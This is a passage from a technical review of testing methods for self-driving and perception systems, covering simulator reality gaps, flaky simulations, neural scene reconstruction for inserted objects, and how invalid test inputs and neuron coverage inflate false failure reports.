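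Yousefizadeh and colleagues suggest that they found no weather violations because InterFuser handles weather well. There are at least two other possible reasons. CARLA's weather doesn't affect the lidar data, so InterFuser could rely on a sensor that real fog would have impaired. The average in *E* can also hide a brief error. If 19 matched pairs agree perfectly and one differs by 10 degrees, the sum is 9 − 19 = −10 and *E* is −0.5, which counts as a pass. In Baresi, Hu, Stocco and Tonella's experiment, InterFuser ran red lights when diffusion models edited its camera images, though the edits themselves may have caused this.

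Simulators also limit which changes a tester can make. Yousefizadeh and colleagues left out a relation that replaces buildings with trees because their platform could not make that change, whereas Deng and colleagues had made it in photographs.

### When the source image is synthetic too

An edited photograph keeps its real sensor noise, worn paint and roadside clutter outside the edited areas, while a rendered image contains these only if somebody modelled them. Scenes rebuilt from recordings reduce this problem, but in an ordinary simulator both images in the pair are synthetic.

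Some of the resulting errors cancel when the two drives are compared, but errors in the changed object do not. If the simulated car pulls slightly to the left in both drives, the difference between the drives may hardly change. If the added parked car has unnaturally crisp outlines, however, the system may detect it sooner than it would a real one.

The reality gap, the difference between simulated observations or behaviour and their real counterparts, may lead to what a survey by Lambertenghi and colleagues calls false confidence or false alarms. An artificially crisp parked car produces false confidence because it makes the simulated test easier than the road. Researchers cannot tell from image quality metrics which of the two problems to expect. According to the survey, better images may leave a system's behaviour unchanged, while a small timing error can change the verdict of a test close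 to a braking threshold. Researchers therefore have to show that a discrepancy changes the system's behaviour and that the changed behaviour changes the verdict.

Few studies are set up to show this. Lambertenghi and colleagues surveyed 235 studies and found that only nine report at least three of the four families of metrics, which range from perception to safety outcomes, and only three report all four. Even those three may not relate the metrics to one another, and the survey's data are not enough to tell how many do. Lambertenghi and colleagues call for researchers to pair simulated runs with physical ones and report all four combinations of pass and fail.

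### A small car and its simulated twin

One early study comes close to this. In *Mind the Gap!*, Stocco, Pulfer and Tonella (2021) compared a physical Donkey Car, a one-sixteenth-scale model, with a simulated copy. The physical track was 11 m long and 52 cm wide. They put a picture of the track into the simulator and matched the camera's height, field of view and frame rate. They trained three steering networks (DAVE-2, Chauffeur and Epoch), once for the physical car and once for the simulated one, and checked that all six versions could drive 50 laps without leaving the track.

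In undisturbed driving, the distributions of steering angles in the simulator and the physical world were statistically indistinguishable, but the distributions of the cars' positions on the track differed. A tester who compared only steering angles would have concluded that the simulator was faithful.

They also altered the camera images during the drive with 19 standard corruptions, each at five strengths. With three networks, this made 285 tests on the physical track and the same 285 in the simulator. They scored each lap from 0 for a clean run to 15 for leaving the track for good in the first sector. The two scores were the same in 165 tests (58%), worse on the physical track in 76 and worse in the simulator in 44.

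The paper reports separately what happened on the physical track to 86 tests that the simulated car had passed. The second row of this table follows approximately from its other totals, which differ slightly from one another:

| | Physical car passes | Physical car fails |
|---|---|---|
| Simulated car passes | 61 | 25 |
| Simulated car fails | about 18 | about 181 |

The physical car thus failed 29% of the tests that passed in the simulator, and passed only about 9% of those that failed there. The second figure is low partly because the physical car failed about 72% of all the tests. Still, a simulated failure raised the chance of a physical one from 72% to about 91%, so it helped predict the result of the same test on the track.

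The results also varied with the type of corruption. With changes to brightness, contrast and colour, the simulated cars passed 18 of 45 tests and the physical cars only 7. With fog, frost, snow and rain, the simulated cars passed 4 of 60 and the physical cars 7, so at least 49 of these tests failed for both. Tests that almost every car fails give little evidence of how well a simulator predicts borderline cases. The weather was a digital overlay for both the simulated and physical cars, so the study compares the two kinds of car, not synthetic and real weather.

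Adversarial perturbations had the opposite effect. They did more harm in the simulator than on the physical track in 16 of 36 tests, and never the reverse. Chauffeur failed under 8 of 12 attacks in simulation and under none on the track. Stocco and colleagues think the noise and variability of real images make the attacks less effective.

They also looked for a way to use fewer physical runs to find the 25 failures that the simulator had missed. Repeating only the passed tests in which the network had been relatively uncertain took 42 runs on the track instead of 86 and found 21 of the 25 failures. They report about 5% missed failures, which is 4 out of all 86 tests, but those 4 are 16% of the 25 failures.

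The reality gap may not explain every mismatch. The networks in the two worlds had the same design but were trained on different data. The 642 runs also allow only one lap per test in each world, so some mismatches may be due to chance.

### Simulators that disagree, with each other and with themselves

Chance can affect test results because many simulators do not reproduce a run exactly. *On Determinism of Game Engines used for Simulation-based Autonomous Vehicle Verification* (2021) found significant variation in CARLA between runs with identical starting conditions and events. *Delta Debugging for Cyber-Physical Systems with Flaky Test Executions* (2026) lists physics calculations, rendering and concurrent processes among the causes of such variation.

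Estimates of how often this changes a test's outcome vary widely. *Detecting and Mitigating Flakiness in REST API Fuzzing* (2026) cites a study in which one third of driving scenarios in CARLA were potentially flaky. In *Machine Learning-based Test Selection for Simulation-based Testing of Self-driving Cars Software* (2022), the share was 1% to 5%, depending on the definition of a failure, and the researchers discarded those tests. Discarding them makes the dataset cleaner, but a safety engineer would probably want to see a drive that sometimes ends in a crash.

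Suppose a car crashes in 10% of runs whether or not the scene contains a parked car. If a tester runs each version once, the car will pass without the parked car and crash with it in 0.9 × 0.1, or 9%, of pairs. In 1,000 pairs, that is about 90 false reports that the parked car caused a crash. With 20 runs of each version, one crash without the parked car and seven with it would be fairly good evidence of an effect, because a split at least that uneven would occur only about 4% of the time if the parked car had no effect.

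For measurements such as the greatest distance from the lane's centre, the tester needs two allowances. Let $\bar y$ and $\bar y'$ be the averages over *n* runs of the source and follow-up drives, and σ the standard deviation between repeated runs. A reasonable rule is to report a violation only if

$$|\bar y' - \bar y| > \varepsilon + 2\sigma\sqrt{2/n}.$$

The tolerance ε covers differences that are real but harmless, and the second term covers random variation between runs. If σ is 5 cm, the second term is 14 cm with one run of each version and 4.5 cm with ten. More runs do not reduce ε, which depends on how much deviation is safe. *Search-based Robustness Testing of Laptop Refurbishing Robotic Software* (2026) grades deviations as minor, small, moderate or large instead of using a single cut-off. It counts only moderate and large deviations as violations and leaves the thresholds to experts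 in the application.

Repeating simulations is especially important after a search. CoCoMEGA favours the pairs with the largest violations and does not simulate the same pair twice. In a noisy simulator, the search tends to select pairs in which chance exaggerated the difference, so the tester should rerun these pairs before reporting them.

A fully deterministic simulator would remove the noise, but it could also hide crashes. If the car misses an obstacle by a centimetre in one run, it will do so in every run, even if a slightly different start would have caused a crash. Small random changes to the starting position would reveal such crashes.

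Different simulators can also give different results for the same test. *Simulator Ensembles for Trustworthy Autonomous Driving Systems Testing* (2025) shows a lane-keeping test that the same driving system fails in the Donkey and BeamNG simulators but passes in Udacity's. Combining simulators helps filter out failures that occur in only one of them. But Lambertenghi and colleagues caution that agreement between simulators does not imply that the result would be the same on a real road. Repeated runs also do not correct an error in the simulator's model, since every run contains it.

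### Testing the simulator itself

Some apparent driving errors are simulator bugs. *DriveFuzz* (2022) generated difficult driving scenarios and found 33 new bugs, some in the driving systems and others in the simulator.

Zhang's thesis, *Validating Autonomous Driving* (2025), applies metamorphic relations to the simulator to tell the two apart. Zhang tests CARLA and a simulator from the carmaker NIO, and reports critical bugs in both. The CARLA tests cover how the simulator places new vehicles and people in a scene, whether its built-in autopilot obeys traffic lights, how robust its built-in pass and fail criteria are, and whether repeated runs agree.

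The parked car example shows how such a relation can separate simulator faults from driving system faults. The tester records the steering and speed commands from the source drive, then replays them in both scenes without the driving system. The parked car is beyond the moving car's path, so the two paths should match to within the simulator's usual variation. If they don't, the simulator is at fault, because the driving system was not running. If they do, the tester can check that the parked car appears at its true position in both the camera image and the lidar data. The driving system is the most likely source of the fault only if both checks pass.

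A violation can also come from the tester's misunderstanding. Zhang therefore treats some relations as hypotheses about how a system works, and investigates a violation before calling it a bug. For example, a tester may assume that a simulator measures a vehicle's position at its centre when it uses the rear axle. The parked car would then stand more than a metre further ahead than the tester intended, and would hide the child for longer.

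## Neural scene reconstruction for inserted objects and new viewpoints

Testers of perception systems add a car to a real street scene either by pasting it into a photograph or by placing it in a three-dimensional reconstruction of the street built from a recorded drive.

### Pasting objects into photographs

In *Semantic Image Fuzzing of AI Perception Systems*, Woodlief, Elbaum and Sullivan (2022) cut cars and pedestrians out of Cityscapes photographs and pasted them into others. Their program edits the hand-drawn labels to match, so if it adds a car, the expected output gains a car with the same outline and is otherwise unchanged.

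The program pastes each car at the pixel position it had in its own photograph, subject to three checks. The vanishing points of the two streets must lie in the same quarter of the image, the car's lower left corner must be on the road, and the car's brightness must be within about 2% of the brightness of the area it covers.

These checks still let through cars of the wrong size. If the camera is 1.5 m above a flat road and the car is 1.5 m tall, the car's roof lines up with the horizon at any distance. A car whose wheels are 60 pixels below the horizon is therefore 60 pixels tall. If the horizon is 30 pixels higher in the new photograph, a real car with its wheels at the same position in the image would be 90 pixels tall, so the pasted one is a third too small. The checks can miss this because two vanishing points in the same quarter of an image can easily be 30 pixels apart.

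Woodlief and colleagues show other faults. One pasted car has a bright reflection on a cloudy street, and none of the pasted cars casts a shadow, because the program doesn't draw shadows. A pasted car also covers whatever was there before, even objects nearer to the camera, and one is pasted over a person walking a dog.

They ran five segmentation networks on 150,000 edited images, of which 50,000 had an added car, 50,000 an added person and 50,000 a recoloured car. They counted an inconsistency when the share of correctly labelled pixels fell by at least one percentage point. Added cars caused 877 of the 1,210 inconsistencies, added people 280 and recolouring 53. They conclude that finding errors requires changing an image's meaning, and that editing a large area is not enough. But recolouring a car leaves its outline, size and shadow intact, so faults in pasting the added objects could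 also explain much of the difference.

The three researchers inspected all the drops of 5 points or more and a tenth of the smaller ones. For four of the five networks, invalid images caused 47% to 75% of the drops between 5 and 10 points, but only 11% to 43% of those between 1 and 5. Some of these rates are based on few images, but developers who follow the suggestion to look at the largest drops first may well start with the images most likely to be invalid.

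Wang and Su (2019), in *Metamorphic Testing for Object Detection Systems*, use a relation that does not require the detector to recognise the pasted object:

$$d(i') \setminus \{o\} = d(i).$$

Here *d* is the detector's output, *i* the original picture, *i′* the edited one and *o* the detection of the pasted object. The detector must find everything in *i′* that it found in *i*. Wang and Su leave out *o* because clumsy blending could affect whether the detector recognises the pasted object. Their program never lets that object overlap another, and resizes it to the average size of objects of its class in the picture, whatever its distance.

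Across eight detectors, including services from Amazon, Google, IBM and Microsoft, 38,345 of 292,206 images (13%) violated the relation. Pasting an object close to an existing one exposed the most failures. In a trial with 14,850 images, it caused 2,529 failures, compared with 1,454 for random positions. These failures might occur because the objects are close together, in which case a real car nearby could cause them too, or they might be caused by the hard edge left by cutting out the pasted object.

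Wang and Su judge naturalness by comparing edge directions in the image before and after the edit, and report a match of at least 98%. A small object changes few edges, so it would score well however odd it looked. A better control, which neither study reports, would be to paste in a car-shaped piece of road and count the failures that pasting alone causes.

### How a recording becomes a scene

Reconstruction avoids cutting and pasting by learning where everything in the street is. A neural radiance field (NeRF) is a network that returns a density and a colour for any point in space. The colour can also depend on the direction of view, which allows for reflections. To render a pixel, the program follows a ray from the camera through that pixel, samples points along it and adds up their colours:

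$$C = \sum_{i=1}^{N} w_i\,c_i, \qquad w_i = \alpha_i \prod_{j<i} (1-\alpha_j), \qquad \alpha_i = 1 - e^{-\sigma_i \delta_i}.$$

Here $c_i$ and $\sigma_i$ are the colour and density at sample *i*, $\delta_i$ is the distance to the next sample, and $\alpha_i$ is the share of the light the sample blocks. The weight $w_i$ is smaller if nearer samples have already blocked most of the light. The exponential is the same as in the fog equation because a radiance field in effect treats a solid surface as extremely dense coloured fog.

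Suppose a ray clips the edge of a red car at 20 m, where α is 0.8, and then hits a grey wall at 60 m, where α is 1. The weights are 0.8 and 0.2, so the pixel is 80% red and 20% grey. During training, the program renders the recorded views and adjusts the network until they match the photographs.

Gaussian splatting instead stores the scene as a list of soft-edged blobs, each with a position, shape, opacity and colour. The program projects the blobs onto the image, sorts them by distance and blends them from front to back with the same weights. This is much faster because it doesn't query a network at many points along every ray. According to *Real2Sim* (2026), a driving simulator that uses Gaussian splatting, explicit blobs also make it possible to edit the scene in real time.

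### Moving vehicles and rendering lidar

A vehicle that moved during the recording needs a model of its own. Yang, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *UniSim*, start from a three-dimensional box around each vehicle in every frame. Points inside the box use the vehicle's own coordinates, so in its model the car stands still however far it drove. The tester can then give the box a new path, leave the car out or add one from another recording. (Some methods learn to separate moving objects without labelled boxes, as *Neural Rendering for Sensor Adaptation in 3D Object Detection* (2025) explains.)

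With blobs, moving a car takes one line of arithmetic. Li, Ni and colleagues (2026), in *DecoupleGS*, rotate and shift each blob's centre μ and its shape Σ:

$$\mu' = R\mu + t, \qquad \Sigma' = R\,\Sigma R^{\top},$$

where *R* is the rotation and *t* the shift. They rotate the direction-dependent colours as well, or a reflection would stay on the wrong side of a car that has turned. Occlusion then follows from the sorting by distance, with no separate check.

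Such edits can expose areas that the camera never recorded. If a tester removes a moving car, the road behind it probably appears in another frame, but the area behind a parked car may not appear in any. UniSim fills in the unseen side of a vehicle by assuming that its left and right sides match, and by learning from other vehicles what the hidden parts usually look like.

The same scene can produce lidar data. UniSim sends a ray along each laser pulse and calculates the expected distance,

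$$D = \sum_i w_i\,t_i,$$

where $t_i$ is the distance of sample *i*. For the ray that clips the red car, this gives 0.8 × 20 + 0.2 × 60 = 28 m, where there is nothing at all. A real pulse would return from the car, the wall or both. UniSim's training pushes the weights towards a single surface, and its median distance error was only 0.10 m. However, a median reveals little about the outlines of objects, where this kind of error occurs.

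*NeuRAD* (Tonderski, Lindström et al., 2024) models the sensors more closely. It learns which laser pulses return no echo, as often happens with glass or a wet road. It also gives each pulse and each row of camera pixels its own timestamp, since a car at 108 km/h travels 3 m during a typical lidar scan of a tenth of a second. *DyRAD* (2026) extends reconstruction to radar, representing the scene as fixed and moving points that reflect the signal.

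### Detectors on real and reconstructed images

Yang and colleagues tested UniSim on PandaSet, a collection of 103 eight-second drives in San Francisco. The detector BEVFormer, which turns camera images into a view from above, had a mean average precision of 40.9 on the real images and 40.2 on images UniSim rendered along the recorded path.

A detector's average score can fall by less than 2% even if it misses different cars in real and rendered images. Yang and colleagues compared the detections directly and found an agreement of 0.82 out of 1. They also passed the detections to a program that plans the car's path. After five seconds, the plans from real and rendered images differed by an average of 6.09, presumably metres. These results are for UniSim, which did best of the three methods they compared, on unaltered scenes.

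In *Are NeRFs ready for autonomous driving?*, Lindström, Hess and colleagues (2024) found much larger differences with NeuRAD. They reconstructed 111 nuScenes drives recorded in daytime without heavy rain, and tested only on frames withheld from the reconstruction. To measure agreement, they treated the detections on one version of the frames, real or rendered, as the correct answers for the other, did the same in reverse and averaged the two scores. Identical detections would score 100.

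| Network | Score on real images | Score on rendered images | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| FCOS3D (objects) | 32.2 | 13.5 | 46.3 |
| PETR (objects) | 38.6 | 20.2 | 55.4 |
| BEVFormer (objects) | 38.4 | 29.1 | 76.6 |
| MapTRv2 (lane lines, road edges, crossings) | 64.5 | 54.0 | 71.8 |

BEVFormer lost 24% of its score on NeuRAD's renderings of nuScenes, although NeuRAD reproduces photographs slightly better than UniSim does. In Tonderski and colleagues' comparison on PandaSet, the typical error works out at about 12 brightness levels per pixel for NeuRAD and 13 for UniSim. The datasets probably explain much of the gap in detection results. Lindström and colleagues point out that nuScenes has lower-resolution cameras and lidars than other large collections. A tester therefore can't rely on a renderer's published results and has to measure the effect of rendering again for each dataset and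 each system under test.

They also reduced the gap by training the networks further on images with typical rendering faults, which raised BEVFormer's score on rendered images to 33.0 and its agreement to 80.7. This is useful to a manufacturer that will install the retrained network, but anyone trying to test a system already on the road would be testing a different system.

### Rendering the unchanged scene first

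The remedy is to render the scene once without any change. Write *x* for the photograph, *R(s)* for the rendering of the unchanged scene and *R(s′)* for the rendering after the change. Then

$$D(R(s')) - D(x) = \big[D(R(s')) - D(R(s))\big] + \big[D(R(s)) - D(x)\big].$$

The bracket on the right is the error due to reconstruction alone. Suppose a network steers 3 degrees to the right on the photograph and 14 degrees to the right on a rendering with a car added in the next lane. The difference is 11 degrees, which exceeds a tolerance of 10 degrees. If the network steers 5 degrees to the right on the rendering without the car, reconstruction accounts for 2 of the 11 degrees and the added car for 9, so the relation holds.

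The source input should therefore be the unchanged rendering, and the photograph should serve only to check it. If the two differ by nearly the tolerance or more, the scene is unsuitable for that relation. This matters even for the best reconstructions. Lambertenghi and colleagues class such images as synthetic, although the program learned their appearance from real measurements.

The check is fair only on frames withheld from training, because training fits the renderer to the frames it uses. Even then, the check is fairly lenient. Yang and colleagues tested image quality by withholding every other frame of a recording made at ten frames per second. At 36 km/h, each withheld frame is only 1 m from a training frame, on the same line of travel.

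Nor does the unchanged rendering test the added car or a new viewpoint. Those need checks of their own.

### Crash tests in reconstructed streets

*NeuroNCAP* (Ljungbergh, Tonderski et al., 2024) comes closest to a full set of checks. It uses NeuRAD to turn 14 nuScenes drives into crash tests modelled on Euro NCAP, the European safety rating for new cars. An inserted vehicle stands in the test car's lane, approaches head-on or crosses from the side. If the car did not react, it would hit the vehicle after about four seconds. The tests are closed-loop, and a simple vehicle model follows the path that the driving network plans. Avoiding the crash earns 5 points, and a slower impact earns up to 4.

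They first replayed the unchanged drives for two driving networks, UniAD and VAD, leaving out pedestrians and anything more than 30 m away. UniAD's detection score was almost the same on real and rendered images (0.490 and 0.489), while VAD's fell from 0.449 to 0.413. The networks' planned paths stayed about as close to the human driver's, with the average error over three seconds rising from 1.16 m to 1.24 m for UniAD and from 1.01 m to 1.16 m for VAD. This comparison can miss a difference between two plans, because both can be 1.2 m from the driver's path but on opposite sides of it.

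They then checked whether the networks detected the added vehicle. At distances of 5 to 25 m, UniAD detected it in 83% to 98% of cases, depending on the type of test. VAD detected it in at least 90% of cases, except in side tests beyond 15 m, where the vehicle is often outside its field of detection. Any overlap with the true position counted as a detection, which is a lenient criterion.

The most convincing check uses a braking rule. It takes the detections from the same rendered images and brakes if anything is less than two seconds ahead. These are the crash rates with a stationary vehicle in the lane:

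| Who decides | With UniAD's detections | With VAD's detections |
|---|---|---|
| Simple braking rule | 9.6% | 6.0% |
| The network's own plan | 87.8% | 96.2% |
| The network's plan, corrected to avoid detected objects | 34.8% | 28.7% |

The information needed to stop was available, but the networks' own plans mostly did not use it. Poor rendering therefore probably does not explain most of these crashes. It could explain some, because each network's planner receives internal features as well as detections, and rendering faults could disturb those features. The braking rule crashed in every head-on test, because only steering can avoid that crash. *VaViM and VaVAM* (2025) later reported 2.38 points in those tests for a newer driving network, compared with at most 1.85 for the braking rule.

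### Leaving the recorded path

A car that swerves, unlike one that only brakes, leaves the recorded path and needs views that no camera recorded. According to *LidaRF* (Sun, Zhuang and colleagues, 2024), street scenes are hard to reconstruct because the camera moves almost in a straight line and records fewer views of each place at higher speeds.

A point near the direction of travel hardly moves in the image as the car approaches it. Many different distances therefore fit the photographs almost equally well. Suppose the program places a parked car at 22 m when it is really at 20 m. From the recorded path the picture looks right. If the tester moves the camera sideways by *b*, the parked car appears out of place by

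$$b\left(1 - \frac{20}{22}\right),$$

measured at its true distance. For a 2 m shift, this is 18 cm, more than the width of many lane lines. Lidar readings prevent much of this error, but Tonderski and colleagues note that a lidar's narrow vertical field misses the upper parts of tall structures nearby.

Lindström and colleagues measured how agreement falls as the camera moves sideways. They used the networks they had retrained to tolerate rendering faults, so an unmodified network would probably do worse.

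| Sideways shift | FCOS3D | PETR | BEVFormer |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 61.6 | 71.3 | 77.4 |
| 1 m | 42.6 | 63.5 | 68.3 |
| 2 m | 39.7 | 53.8 | 59.5 |

UniSim lost less on PandaSet, where a shift of 2 m lowered BEVFormer's score from 40.2 to 37.0.

Rendering causes only part of this, because a real camera moved 2 m to the left would also see some objects better and others worse. Unfamiliar views also reduce performance. When Lindström and colleagues turned the cameras by 30 degrees, MapTRv2's score fell from 56.0 to 19.3. After training on rotated renderings as well, it scored 43.3 at the same angle. Lack of training on such views therefore explains much of the loss, although the extra training may also have taught the network to ignore rendering faults at those angles.

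A tester could separate the causes by driving the same street twice, in different lanes, then reconstructing it from one recording and comparing the result with photographs from the other drive. The traffic would differ, but lane lines, kerbs and parked cars would mostly be the same.

Some newer programs repair poor views instead. *ConFixGS* (2026) does this with a diffusion model. This may improve the views' appearance, but it brings back the risk that the model invents part of the road.

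### Light that belongs to another street

A basic reconstruction stores the colour the camera recorded, which depends on both the surface and the light that fell on it. A car recorded in the shade therefore stays dark when a tester moves it into the sun. Its shadow lies on the road, outside the car's bounding box, so the reconstruction may learn the shadow as part of the road and leave it there after the car has gone. UniSim leaves lighting and weather to future work.

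Li and colleagues correct the lighting on added vehicles. Their program averages the colours of the background blobs around the car, giving more weight to nearer ones, and uses the result to adjust the car's colours. It also darkens the road under the car, more strongly in bright light than under an overcast sky. This should remove the most obvious mismatches. But a background blob's colour depends on both the surface and the light falling on it, so a car beside a dark hedge could come out too dark.

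The program also discards the blobs that contribute least to a vehicle's appearance. Together with further compression, this raised the speed from 12.1 to 38.5 frames per second in the densest traffic tested, with hardly any loss of image quality. The higher speed makes tests with many added vehicles practical.

### Relations that suit a reconstructed scene

A metamorphic relation works on a reconstructed scene if the response it requires is much larger than the error that reconstruction causes before the scene is changed. For example, a steering error of 2 degrees hardly affects a test of whether the vehicle brakes for a stationary car. A relation that allows the steering to change by only 1 degree would be useless in that scene, because the reconstruction error alone could exceed the limit.

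| Change | Required output | Suitable? |
|---|---|---|
| Stationary vehicle 10 to 25 m ahead in the lane | brake or steer round it | yes, if the system detects the vehicle |
| Vehicle removed from another lane | other detections stay the same | yes, compared with the unchanged rendering |
| Camera up to 1 m to the side | steer back towards the lane's centre | only after a check at that distance |
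| Camera 2 m to the side, or turned by 15 degrees or more | lane lines at their new positions | not without photographs from there |
| Vehicle within a few metres | brake | doubtful, because of visible rendering faults |
| Pedestrian steps into the road | brake | not with UniSim, NeuRAD or NeuroNCAP |

NeuroNCAP leaves out pedestrians because NeuRAD models every moving object as rigid, which a walking person is not. This is a serious gap because pedestrians are among the people such tests most need to protect.

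Rain and night are also poor candidates, because they change the light, the road surface and the reflections at once. Fog is more promising, because a reconstruction supplies the distances that the fog equation needs. If the recording were overcast and the camera stayed on its original path, the main remaining errors would be those already measured by rendering the scene unchanged.

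## How invalid inputs produce false failure reports

Whichever method produces the follow-up inputs, a small share of invalid ones can cause most of the reported failures, because systems usually violate the relation far more often on invalid inputs than on valid ones. Suppose a tester makes 1,000 follow-up inputs, of which 5% are invalid. If the system violates the relation on 80% of the 50 invalid inputs and on 4% of the 950 valid ones, the tester gets 78 failure reports, of which 40 are false.

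In general, if *u* is the share of invalid inputs, *a* the violation rate on them and *b* the violation rate on valid inputs, then

$$\text{share of false reports} = \frac{u\,a}{u\,a + (1-u)\,b}.$$

As the system improves, *b* falls and the share rises:

| Violation rate on valid inputs | True reports | False reports | Share false |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4% | 38 | 40 | 51% |
| 1% | 9.5 | 40 | 81% |
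| 0.1% | about 1 | 40 | 98% |

When the system fails on 1% of valid inputs, about four in five failure reports are false. The total number of reports has fallen by only 37%, from 78 to about 50, even though the system fails on valid inputs a quarter as often as before, so the raw count understates the improvement. To keep false reports below a tenth of the total at this failure rate, no more than about 1.4 of every 1,000 inputs could be invalid.

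The same arithmetic applies to inputs whose expected output is wrong, and a better system can violate the relation more often on such inputs. If a generator turns a house number 5 into a 1 and the test still expects a 5, a perfect classifier fails every time because it answers 1, while a poor classifier may answer 5 and pass.

A check on randomly chosen images can therefore greatly overstate how many of the failure-causing images are valid. This may partly explain why human judges accepted 99.7% of DILLEMA's random sample but only 82.7% of the images that a classifier got wrong.

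### Failures found in better systems

An experiment with the test generator DeepJanus found the same pattern. Riccio and Tonella designed the tool (*Model-based Exploration of the Frontier of Behaviours for Deep Learning System Testing*, 2020) to find a system's frontier, the pairs of similar inputs where the system handles one correctly and fails on the other. DeepJanus starts from an input the system handles correctly, then bends the lines of a digit or the centre line of a simulated road until the system fails. It favours pairs that differ from those it has already found.

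They compared a better and a worse version of two systems, a digit classifier and a lane-keeping network. The digit classifiers had the same design and training images but different learning rates, and their accuracies were 99.1% and 84.3%. The lane-keeping networks drove in the BeamNG simulator. The worse one was trained on a single wavy road, while the better one's training included 30 more varied roads.

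| System | Invalid failures, worse version | Invalid failures, better version |
|---|---|---|
| Digit classifier | 8 of 90 (9%) | 21 of 90 (23%) |
| Lane keeping | 173 of 229 (76%) | 141 of 142 (99%) |

The two rows use different tests of validity. A digit counted as invalid if the one person who looked at it named a different digit from the original. The form offered only the digits 0 to 9, so the result does not separate unreadable images from clear images of another digit. A road counted as invalid if its tightest bend had a radius below 47 feet (14 m), the recommended minimum in American highway guidelines for the car's speed of 15 miles per hour. Some real streets have tighter corners, so a car designed for those streets would have to handle some of the roads counted as invalid.

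The calculation above explains only part of this result, because it assumes that both versions are tested on the same 1,000 inputs. DeepJanus searches separately for each version and keeps changing the input until that version fails. It has to search further from ordinary inputs to make a better system fail, so the share of invalid inputs also rises. The extra distance can be small, as the better classifier's failing digits were on average only about 3% further from a standard printed digit than the worse classifier's.

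Riccio and Tonella regard invalid failures as good news, since a system that fails only outside its domain has passed the test. This is reasonable, but a tester has to check validity to know that the failures are all outside the domain. On all roads, the better network had 142 failures and the worse one had 229. On valid roads, the better network had 1 failure and the worse one had 56. The road where the better network failed met the guideline by only 11 cm.

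### Three generators and eight digit classifiers

Dola and colleagues measured how many invalid tests DeepXplore, DLFuzz and DeepConcolic generate. DeepConcolic combines runs on actual images with symbolic reasoning about which inputs would activate more of the network.

The generators tested four classifiers of handwritten digits and four of house numbers, with accuracies from 94.7% to 99.1%. DeepXplore and DLFuzz started from 500 images of each kind, and DeepConcolic from a single image. The autoencoder-based validator DAIV then accepted or rejected each test. Its error rates were at most 6.2% on unaltered digits and on anomalies, which were pictures of other things.

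DAIV rejected 42% of the tests on average, but the rate varied so much that the average is a poor guide to any particular generator. It rejected every DeepConcolic test for all eight classifiers. It rejected more than 90% of the handwritten digits to which DeepXplore had added a patch, but fewer than 1% of those with blacked-out squares. For brightness changes, it rejected 94% of the tests for one digit classifier and fewer than 1% for two others.

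The main objection to the 42% figure is that most of it depends on DAIV's classification of tests as valid or invalid. Dola and colleagues repeated the check with PixelCNN++, a generative model that computes an image's probability directly. It also rejected every DeepConcolic test, but its results differed from DAIV's on DLFuzz's handwritten digits. PixelCNN++ rejected all of them, whereas DAIV had rejected 36% to 46% for three classifiers and fewer than 1% for the fourth.

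People accept many images that such models reject. In the later study by Riccio and Tonella, DAIV rejected 59 of the 99 DLFuzz digits on which people agreed, although people accepted them all. So the invalid share of this tool's digits can be anywhere from none to all, depending on the judge. (The studies used separate runs, and the later one altered only 5s.)

The 42% is therefore an estimate of how many tests are unlikely under the training data, and the share that people would reject could be much lower. For a digit classifier, human judgement is the better standard, because the expected output is the digit a person would read. The finding about DeepConcolic is stronger because two models gave the same result, but neither study collected human judgements of its images.

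### Why neuron coverage can favour unnatural images

All three generators try to increase neuron coverage, the share of a network's neurons that at least one test activates. If *N* is the set of neurons, *T* the set of tests and *t* a threshold that the tester chooses, then

$$\mathrm{NC}(T) = \frac{|\{n \in N : \mathrm{out}(n,x) > t \ \text{for some}\ x \in T\}|}{|N|},$$

where out(*n*, *x*) is the output of neuron *n* for test *x*. If ordinary road images activate four neurons of a six-neuron network, coverage is 67%. If a completely white image activates a fifth neuron, coverage rises to 83%, although the white image has no correct steering angle.

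Coverage measures for neural networks are based on code coverage, the share of a program's lines that the tests run. Code coverage matters because tests cannot find a fault in a line they never run. In ordinary software, invalid inputs mostly run the code that checks inputs and handles errors. But Dola and colleagues point out that in a neural network, invalid inputs activate many of the same neurons as valid ones and count just as much towards coverage.

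One study compared the coverage of valid and invalid tests for eight networks, three generators and four coverage measures, a total of 96 comparisons. The invalid tests matched or exceeded the valid ones in 72% of these. However, a third of the comparisons involve DeepConcolic, which had no valid tests, so those comparisons were certain to count towards the 72%. In the published tables for the other two generators, the invalid tests matched or exceeded the valid ones in 38 of 64 comparisons (59%), 27 for DeepXplore and 11 for DLFuzz, several of them ties.

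More tests usually cover more neurons, so unequal numbers of valid and invalid tests could also affect the comparison. In an illustration that avoids this problem by using 100 of each, DeepXplore's valid tests activated 36 of a small network's 52 neurons, its invalid tests activated 35, and the two sets together activated 42. A tester who wanted high coverage would have a reason to keep the invalid tests.

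Ordinary images leave many neurons inactive. In *DeepXplore* (2017), the 10,000 standard test images of handwritten digits together activated only 58%, 76% and 84% of the neurons in three networks. To raise coverage further, a tool must make images that differ from all of these, and distorting an image is an easy way to do that. *Structural Coverage Criteria for Neural Networks Could Be Misleading* (2019) similarly argues that when measures divide the possible activations more finely, natural images are sparse in the resulting space, while adversarial ones are found throughout it.

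In *Is Neuron Coverage a Meaningful Measure for Testing Deep Neural Networks?*, Harel-Canada, Wang and colleagues (2020) tested whether neuron coverage is related to the naturalness of test images. They took two standard methods for making adversarial perturbations and added a reward for spreading activation evenly over a layer's neurons. By varying the reward's strength and other settings, they made 2,095 sets of 100 images each, with different levels of coverage. They then correlated coverage with two automatic measures of naturalness, FID and the Inception Score, for two classifiers of small photographs and two steering networks.

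Only 1 of the 64 correlations was strong and linked higher coverage to more natural images, while 44 linked it to less natural images. Many of the 44 were weak or statistically insignificant, and 100 images is a very small sample for FID, which is higher when images are less natural. The results also depended on the method. For one steering network at one threshold, the correlation between coverage and FID was 0.97 with one method and −0.22 with the other. These results are good evidence that raising coverage does not make images more natural, and moderate evidence that it often makes them less natural.

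Higher coverage did not reliably expose more errors either. A further 64 correlations compared coverage with the share of images that fooled the network. Only 2 were strong and positive, and 33 were negative. *Revisiting Neuron Coverage Metrics and Quality of Deep Neural Networks* (2022) describes a separate study in which training on coverage-guided tests raised coverage without a matching improvement in the networks' quality.

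The problem also affects driving tests, because DeepTest uses neuron coverage to guide its search for combinations of transformations. Harel-Canada and colleagues ran the published code of DeepTest and DeepXplore and found that many driving scenes had turned completely white but kept their original steering labels. They do not report how many, so their finding does not show how many of DeepTest's published violations are false.

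Neuron coverage may still be useful if something else keeps the images valid. Dola and colleagues changed DeepXplore's search to maximise

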